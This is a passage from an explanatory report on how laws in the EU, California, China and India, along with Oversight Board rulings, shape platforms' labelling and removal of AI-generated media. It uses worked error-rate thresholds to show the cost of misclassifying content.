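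The European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply with Article 50. The article's duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that do not sign the Code must still obey the article. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories agree to mark output in several layers, including digitally signed metadata.

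The Code's second draft, from March 2026, proposed one icon for fully generated content and another for human-made content that AI had partly modified. Sekwenz points out that these categories don't settle when an edited recording becomes a deep fake, since noise reduction, colour correction or automatic subtitles may not make it one. The draft left the scope of the main definitions to separate Commission guidelines, which Rijsbosch and colleagues later used to classify posts. The heron photograph, with its partly invented feathers, would still be hard to classify.

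Platforms' own responsibility comes mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. One possible measure, in Article 35(1)(k), is to prominently mark generated or manipulated media that resembles something real and falsely appears authentic, and to give users an easy way to indicate such content. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one doesn't mention AI, so it can include a picture altered by hand. It still leaves out miscaptioned media, such as the earthquake photograph, although such media made up most of the misleading posts in the Community Notes dataset.

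Article 35(1)(k) is one item on a list of measures, so it doesn't require a platform to label every deep fake or set a deadline for any single post. But a platform that adopts the measure has to decide which uploads qualify, usually without knowing how they were made. Sekwenz warns that users may be poor at identifying synthetic media, or may deliberately report genuine footage as fake. For example, a politician's supporters could report a genuine video thousands of times to support the politician's false claim that it is fake. The Commission's election guidelines also recommend that a label stay on a post when users share it within the same platform, which would spread a mistaken label along with the post.

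### California's duty to read the file

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 by AB 853, requires large platforms to check whether the content they distribute contains provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. If the data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, the platform must tell users that the data is available and let them inspect it. To the extent technically feasible, the platform also may not knowingly remove this data or digital signatures.

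The platform has to preserve and show a valid Content Credential if the flood photographer's picture arrives with one, but this duty does not require it to run a classifier or investigate when a forger's picture arrives with no metadata. A platform could therefore comply fully and still leave most deceptive fakes unlabelled. The benefit is that it would rarely have to rely on a statistical guess to accuse a photographer of faking a picture.

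The law still leaves platforms some judgment. A platform that knew about the flaw in Nikon's system could hardly treat the AI-generated pug's valid credential as reliable evidence that a camera captured the image. The word "reliably" also gives platforms a reason to check for revoked certificates, although the law does not set out a procedure.

The amendment applies to platforms from 1 January 2027. Many would have to change their software to comply, since the platforms in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test removed most of the original signals from uploaded files. Camera and phone makers have until 2028 to give users of new devices the option to record provenance data.

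### Graded labels in China and checks before posting in India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require platforms to look for evidence but let them express uncertainty. Generators must add a visible label to content that could mislead the public and an implicit one to the file's metadata. Article 6 then gives a platform three main outcomes:

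- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform must label it as generated.
- If the metadata contains no such mark but the uploader declares the use of AI, the label must tell viewers that the content may be generated.
- If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected of being generated.

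The wording of the label thus reflects the type of evidence, which is more informative than a single "AI" label, but it doesn't reflect the strength of the evidence. If 1% of posts were synthetic, only 31% of the posts labeled "suspected" because of a classifier like Meta's would be synthetic. An uploader's declaration leads to the weaker-sounding "may be", but it would often be better evidence, since most people have little reason to declare falsely that they used AI.

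India requires large platforms to decide sooner. Amendments to its Information Technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover "synthetically generated information", meaning artificially created or altered audio or visual content that appears real and that people are likely to take for a real person or event. The definition excludes routine good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction. Before publishing content, a social media service with at least five million registered users in India must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the content if either step shows that it is.

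The same amendments shortened India's removal deadlines. Platforms have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or a formal government notice. They have two hours, down from 24, to act on an individual's complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including artificially morphed images. An impersonation complaint can require the platform to decide whether a video is authentic, since a politician might describe a genuine but embarrassing video as morphed. A platform that receives a court order does not have to make that decision, because a judge has already found the content unlawful.

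The table adds the penalties and shows when each duty applies.

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Time allowed | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | Platforms that mainly host users' content, and sites that regularly publish such images | A valid request on behalf of the person shown | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | Enforced since 19 May 2026 |
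| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Their own system's output | Disclosure by first exposure | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| DSA, Article 35(1)(k) | Services with 45 million monthly EU users | A systemic risk | No fixed limit per post | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| California, AB 853 | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Standard provenance data in a file | No fixed limit per post | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Starts 1 January 2027 |
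| India, labels | Social media services with 5 million Indian users | A declaration or technical check | Before publication | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| India, removal | Online intermediaries | An official order, or a complaint about intimate or impersonating content | 3 hours, or 2 hours | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts | In force since 20 February 2026 |
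| China, labels | Services that distribute online content | Metadata, a declaration or detected traces | No fixed limit per post | Set by other laws | In force since 1 September 2025 |

India's penalty could be the most serious for a large platform, because a platform that loses immunity could face claims over what its users post, with no fixed cap on the total.

### What a platform can check in the time allowed

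Supporters of short deadlines argue that harm from an intimate image grows with every hour it stays online. The FTC warns consumers that such images, including AI-generated ones, "can spread quickly and cause real harm". Other users can save and repost the picture before a moderator decides, and removing the original will not remove those copies. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but it cannot undo the views a picture has already had. If a picture gains 1,000 views an hour, it will have about 2,000 by a two-hour deadline and 48,000 by a 48-hour one.

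A rule that covers both real and forged images also means that victims don't have to claim an image is fake to get protection. If the law covered only forgeries, the platform might ask the woman with the nude picture for evidence about her body or her private photographs. These are good reasons to act quickly when the person shown has not consented. They are weaker for political footage, because its value often depends on people seeing it straight away, and restoring a video of police violence a week after a protest does not undo the loss.

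In forty-eight hours, a platform can contact the person who made a request, compare the picture with known copies and ask the uploader for an explanation. It may not be able to settle a dispute about consent in that time, especially if the uploader does not reply. Establishing authenticity can take much longer, since a fact-checker may need the original file or a witness. Even the first Community Note on an AI image usually appears well after India's two-hour limit has passed, and it is only one user's opinion.

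Only software is fast enough to check posts before publication. In the earlier example of five million posts a day with a 1% base rate, Meta's classifier would flag about 139,000 posts a day. If a reviewer spent one minute on each, the platform would need about 290 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and a minute is rarely long enough to trace a picture to its source. Without those reviewers, the platform would either label about 96,000 authentic posts a day as synthetic or raise the classifier's threshold and miss more fakes.

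## What happens when removals and labels rest on uncertain judgments?

A platform often has to decide whether to label, demote or remove a post before anyone can establish where it came from. How sure it should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

### A threshold for each action

Let p be the probability that a post is synthetic. C_FP is the cost of acting against an authentic post, and C_FN is the harm from a synthetic post that the action would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

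p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If acting on authentic media is as harmful as failing to act on synthetic media, the platform should remove or label an item when the probability that it is synthetic is above 50%. If acting wrongly does nine times as much harm, the platform should wait until that probability reaches 90%.

Both harms depend on which action the platform takes. The table uses invented figures for a fabricated news video that would do 10 units of harm if the platform left it alone.

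| Action | Cost if the post is authentic | Harm prevented if it is synthetic | Better than doing nothing | Better than the next milder action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 4 | above 20% | – |
| Reduced reach | 4 | 6 | above 40% | above 60% |
| Removal | 40 | 10 | above 80% | above 90% |

The last column matters because a platform that can label a post should not remove it merely because removal is better than doing nothing. With a 1% base rate, a post flagged by Meta's classifier had a 31% chance of being synthetic. Given these costs, that justifies only a label. If an independent reviewer agreed and the chance rose to 72%, the platform could justify reducing the post's reach but not removing it.

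An unqualified "AI-generated" label would be false on more than two-thirds of these posts and would do more harm than the table assumes, so the label would have to say only that the post may be synthetic. The platform also can't use a classifier's raw score as p, because a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if nine in ten posts with that score on that platform are synthetic.

The answer also depends on whose losses the platform counts. The earlier calculation for the TAKE IT DOWN Act applied this rule using only the company's losses, so its 0.9% threshold left out any loss to a photographer or the public.

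Meta already enforces its rules in general with separate thresholds for demoting and removing posts. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* explains that Meta's classifiers produce a confidence score for whether a post breaks a rule. Meta may demote a post if the score is high but not high enough for immediate removal, and it can change the thresholds in a crisis. These scores estimate whether a post breaks a rule, not whether it is synthetic.

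### What Europe's database records

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and the European Commission collects the statements in a public database. Sekwenz filtered the database for the content type "Synthetic Media" and found 153.1 million statements from September 2023 to late April 2026. About 129.8 million recorded a removal, 19.1 million a demotion and 1.4 million a label.

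The form records what kind of content an item is separately from the rule it broke, so the figures don't show that platforms remove synthetic media 90 times as often as they label it. The sample entry in the European Commission's *API and Schema* marks one item as video, audio and synthetic media, and gives "cyber violence against women" as the violation. A platform that removed an AI-generated advertisement because it was fraudulent could likewise tick "synthetic media", although it would have removed the same advertisement if it had been filmed with actors.

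The label count is probably far below the number of labels platforms apply. TikTok alone reported 1.3 billion labelled videos worldwide by November 2025. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), platforms use the form to state whether the content was illegal or incompatible with their rules. An informative label on a permitted post fits neither description, so platforms may not file a statement for it.

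Facebook and Instagram submitted about 98% of the synthetic media statements, so the totals mostly reflect how Meta fills in the form. Sekwenz also points out that the totals count statements, not unique items. Platforms reported acting on their own initiative in 98% of cases, so user reports seem to have prompted few of these decisions. The totals don't show how many of the decisions were right.

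### Mistakes in both directions

Some genuine photographs have received AI labels. Meta's "Made with AI" label was applied to photographs after minor retouching, and Google's detector flagged politicians' pictures, possibly by mistake. Creators fear such labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) includes an interview with a magazine creator who used generative fill to fit pictures to a layout. The creator had not disclosed this, and worried that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another artist interviewed described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours.

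These were two creators in a small study, but larger experiments suggest their fear is reasonable. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. If a wrong label did 4 units of harm instead of 1 in the example above, the threshold for labelling would rise from 20% to 50%.

Wrongful removal can deprive the public of evidence. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content. Its automated systems then removed a genuine Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza under its rules on graphic violence. Meta restored the video with a warning screen once the Oversight Board took up the case. The case shows the danger of a low removal threshold, although no one had mistaken the footage for a fake.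 A synthetic media classifier with a similarly low threshold could do the same damage.

Fakes also stay up after people report them. One video added chants of "Duterte" and a Filipino patriotic song to footage of a protest in Serbia to make it look like a rally in the Netherlands for the arrested former president of the Philippines. The original post drew about 100,000 views. When a user reported a reshared copy, Meta closed the report without human review. The user appealed, and a human reviewer left the video up. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, but Meta did not apply their ratings because the audio or captions differed.

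### The Oversight Board's rulings

The Oversight Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post. Its recent cases include these six:

| Video | Ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Footballer Ronaldo Nazário appearing to endorse a game | 2025 | Overturned Meta's decision to keep it up |
| Serbian protest presented as a rally for Duterte | November 2025 | Stays up, but needed a "High-Risk" label |
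| Invented destruction in Haifa | March 2026 | Needed a "High Risk AI" label, not removal |
| Sexualised impersonation of a woman | June 2026 | Removal |
| Scottish councillor appearing to excuse rape by refugees | September 2026 | Removal as hate speech |
| Health campaigner appearing to give diet advice | September 2026 | Removal |

In the Haifa case, the Oversight Board had no real doubt that the video was fake, yet it rejected removal. It follows international human rights standards, which require a restriction on speech to be the least intrusive one that works, and it does not accept preventing deception alone as a sufficient reason for a restriction. The video was unlikely to cause imminent violence, so a label was enough. Some members disagreed and wanted posts with such labels to have their reach reduced too, because a "High Risk AI" label alone only shows a warning to people who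 try to reshare the post.

This reasoning exposes a gap in the cost rule, which treats the removal of a synthetic post as free. If removing one costs E in lost expression, removal beats doing nothing only when

p × (C_FN − E) > (1 − p) × C_FP

When E is larger than the harm that removal would prevent, the left side is negative and no probability is high enough to justify removal. A perfect detector would not have changed the Board's ruling on the Haifa video.

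People can agree that a video is fake and still disagree about whether to remove or label it, as the councillor's case shows. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the councillor and another person reported the video, and both appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label.

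A majority of the Oversight Board found that the post accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, and ordered its removal as hate speech. A minority thought it was political speech attacking the politician's supposed views. Members also disagreed about what should have happened if the post had not been hate speech. Most favoured a "High Risk AI" label, some preferred the milder "AI info" label, and others wanted removal, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

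In the campaigner's case, someone altered a genuine news interview so that the young woman appeared to claim an official health role and give advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover invented conduct. The Oversight Board overturned that decision. It went further on sexualised impersonations, calling them "non-consensual by default", according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). The person shown would then not have to prove that she had refused.

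The two September rulings came with nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). One is that Meta prioritise AI content when users report it (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Meta must respond to recommendations but does not have to follow them. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, describes Meta's reply to the seven recommendations from the Haifa case. Meta declined to write a separate standard for AI-generated content, said that one recommendation already matched its practice and three were partly in place, and was still assessing the other two, one of which was to use its high-risk labels more often.

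European fact-checkers also consider Meta's threshold for labels too high. In a comment on a case about an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, their standards network argued for a label whenever a post has a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public (EFCSN, 2026). Meta's rule requires a "particularly high risk". The Board never decided the case because the user deleted the post.

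### How labels change what people believe

A label can affect belief in the post that carries it and in the posts around it. Wittenberg and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk reviews, compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that warn that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings about deception, with or without the AI information, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

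Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, as intended. But people also became more sceptical of true claims with a labelled image and more receptive to false claims with an unlabelled, human-made one. They were treating a label about the image as a judgment on whether the claim was true. The earthquake photograph with a false Haifa caption could therefore become more persuasive on a platform that labelled every synthetic image correctly.

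Labelling is also incomplete, so a missing label should make a viewer only slightly less suspicious of a post. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample of 400 posts, 10.8% of all posts were deepfakes, compared with at least 7.5% of unlabelled posts (29 of at most 386).

More detailed disclosures do not necessarily restore trust. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed disclosures on news articles led more readers to check sources but reduced readers' trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they had said they preferred detail. In LeeYouk's own study, 15 viewers examined posts about the US-Iran conflict alongside records of how creators had used AI. They often approved of a disclosure without trusting what the picture showed. That may be the right response, since an honest account of how someone made an image doesn't show that the event happened.

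### Appeals and proof

A photographer whose picture is wrongly labeled as AI can offer the original camera file, a valid Content Credential, other frames from the same shoot or the name of a witness. How much this helps depends on how many honest users could provide similar evidence.

Suppose a picture flagged by a classifier has a 31% chance of being synthetic, and the platform asks for a signed original. If 60% of honest photographers can supply one but only 1% of people who post fakes can, a signed original reduces the chance to 0.7%, and failure to supply one raises it to 52%. Among users with older phones, perhaps only 5% of honest photographers could supply one, so failure should raise the chance only to 32%. Failure is similarly weak evidence against witnesses in a war zone where few people sign recordings.

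Users also need to know what they are contesting. Sekwenz argues that a platform should explain why it labelled a post, which parts it considers generated and what consequences followed, and should let the user provide context. A photographer who learns only that "AI was detected" can't tell whether the label came from a watermark, a classifier or an editing tool's metadata, and would need different evidence to contest each.

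Europe's public database of statements of reasons can't show whether platforms tell users how to seek redress. The law requires each statement to include that information, but *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that the database has no field for it. Platforms may still be telling users, since the statements users receive may contain more than the public copies.

The Oversight Board hears appeals from users whose posts Meta removed and from users who reported posts that stayed up. But it is too slow to correct most mistakes while they matter. It ruled on the Haifa and councillor videos roughly nine and ten months after they appeared.

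### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A classifier might have a 2% false positive rate for most users but 6% for those who post compressed footage from cheap phones. With a 1% base rate and the recall of Meta's classifier, a flagged post would have about a 30% chance of being synthetic if it came from the first group and about 13% if it came from the second. On the invented costs above, only flagged posts from the first group should be labeled.

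Platforms have made errors and been inconsistent when labeling other kinds of misinformation. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings, which found that 37.3% of the videos examined carried a warning despite containing benign information, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had no warning. A study of Twitter found that labeling was inconsistent across languages and formats. Neither study tested AI labels, but those that depend on classifiers and moderators could have similar problems.

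Human review is also unevenly available. During the June 2025 war, Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and in the Philippines, where the person who posted the Haifa video was based, but none in Iran. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish how well its detection tools perform in each language and country, which would let outsiders look for such gaps. The Board also noted that deepfakes disproportionately target women in politics, journalism and activism, and that local politicians often lack the resources to respond.

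### When "synthetic" could mean that nobody looks for a child

The consequences of error are extreme for hotlines that receive reports of child sexual abuse images. Hotlines seek the removal of such an image whether or not they judge it to be synthetic, but that judgment can affect whether police search for the child. A false positive here means an analyst classes a photograph of a real child as AI-generated and the child gets no help. A miss means investigators spend time looking for a child who does not exist.

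Suppose that giving up the search for a real child is 1,000 times as bad as searching for a child who doesn't exist. A hotline should then stop looking only when the chance that the image is synthetic exceeds 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If half of the reported images were synthetic and a classifier had the same error rates as Meta's, an image flagged as synthetic would have a 97.8% chance of being synthetic. That is below the threshold, and 22 of every 1,000 flagged images would show a real child.

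Those error rates come from ordinary social media posts and may be higher for abuse images. Few outsiders can check, because the law prevents most researchers from holding such material. A child may also have been harmed even if an image is synthetic, since an offender may have used AI to alter a photograph of a real child. A hotline could use a classifier to prioritize images that look authentic, but it should not use one to close a case.

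### Judging harm first

Many of these difficulties would shrink if platforms first asked whether a post causes harm or deceives people about something important, and investigated its authenticity only if the decision depended on it. Most platforms already do something similar, at least in their written policies. The University of Chicago describes a study by Gao of 40 platforms, in which 27 had rules on AI-generated content and 25 of those said they apply their existing content rules to it.

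A 2024 case shows the weakness of basing rules on the technology used to make a video. Someone had edited a video so that President Biden appeared to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's policy on manipulated media then covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they had not said. The Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up because it was made without AI and showed an invented action rather than invented speech. Under a rule about harm or deception, Meta could have judged the video on its merits. Such a rule could also cover miscaptioned footage.

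Judging harm first would also make detectors more useful. Suppose a first check of five million daily posts finds 50,000 that could do serious harm, and 11% of these are synthetic, as in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample. Meta's classifier would flag about 5,600 of them, and 84% of those flags would be correct, compared with 31% on the full stream. Reviewers who had one minute for each of 139,000 flagged posts could spend 25 minutes on each. But if the false positive rate on grainy conflict footage were 10%, only about half the flags would be correct. The first check would also miss some harmful posts.

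The main objection is that harm often depends on authenticity. The video of the Scottish councillor was a smear because she never made the remarks, but if she had, it would have been important evidence for her voters. A moderator who judges only the words would treat a real video and a fake one the same way. Rules about harm can also lead platforms to remove genuine footage, as happened with the Al-Shifa video. Members of the Oversight Board disagreed about whether the councillor's video was hate speech, even after studying it at length.

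Platforms have a much stronger reason to judge harm first when they remove media than when they label it. A platform can remove an intimate image posted without consent without checking whether the image is synthetic. But it has to investigate authenticity before removing an alleged smear or footage of a supposed war crime, because a mistake could destroy evidence. A platform can label a file as having a valid credential or a detected watermark without judging harm, provided that the label describes the file's origin and does not imply that the claim in the caption is false.
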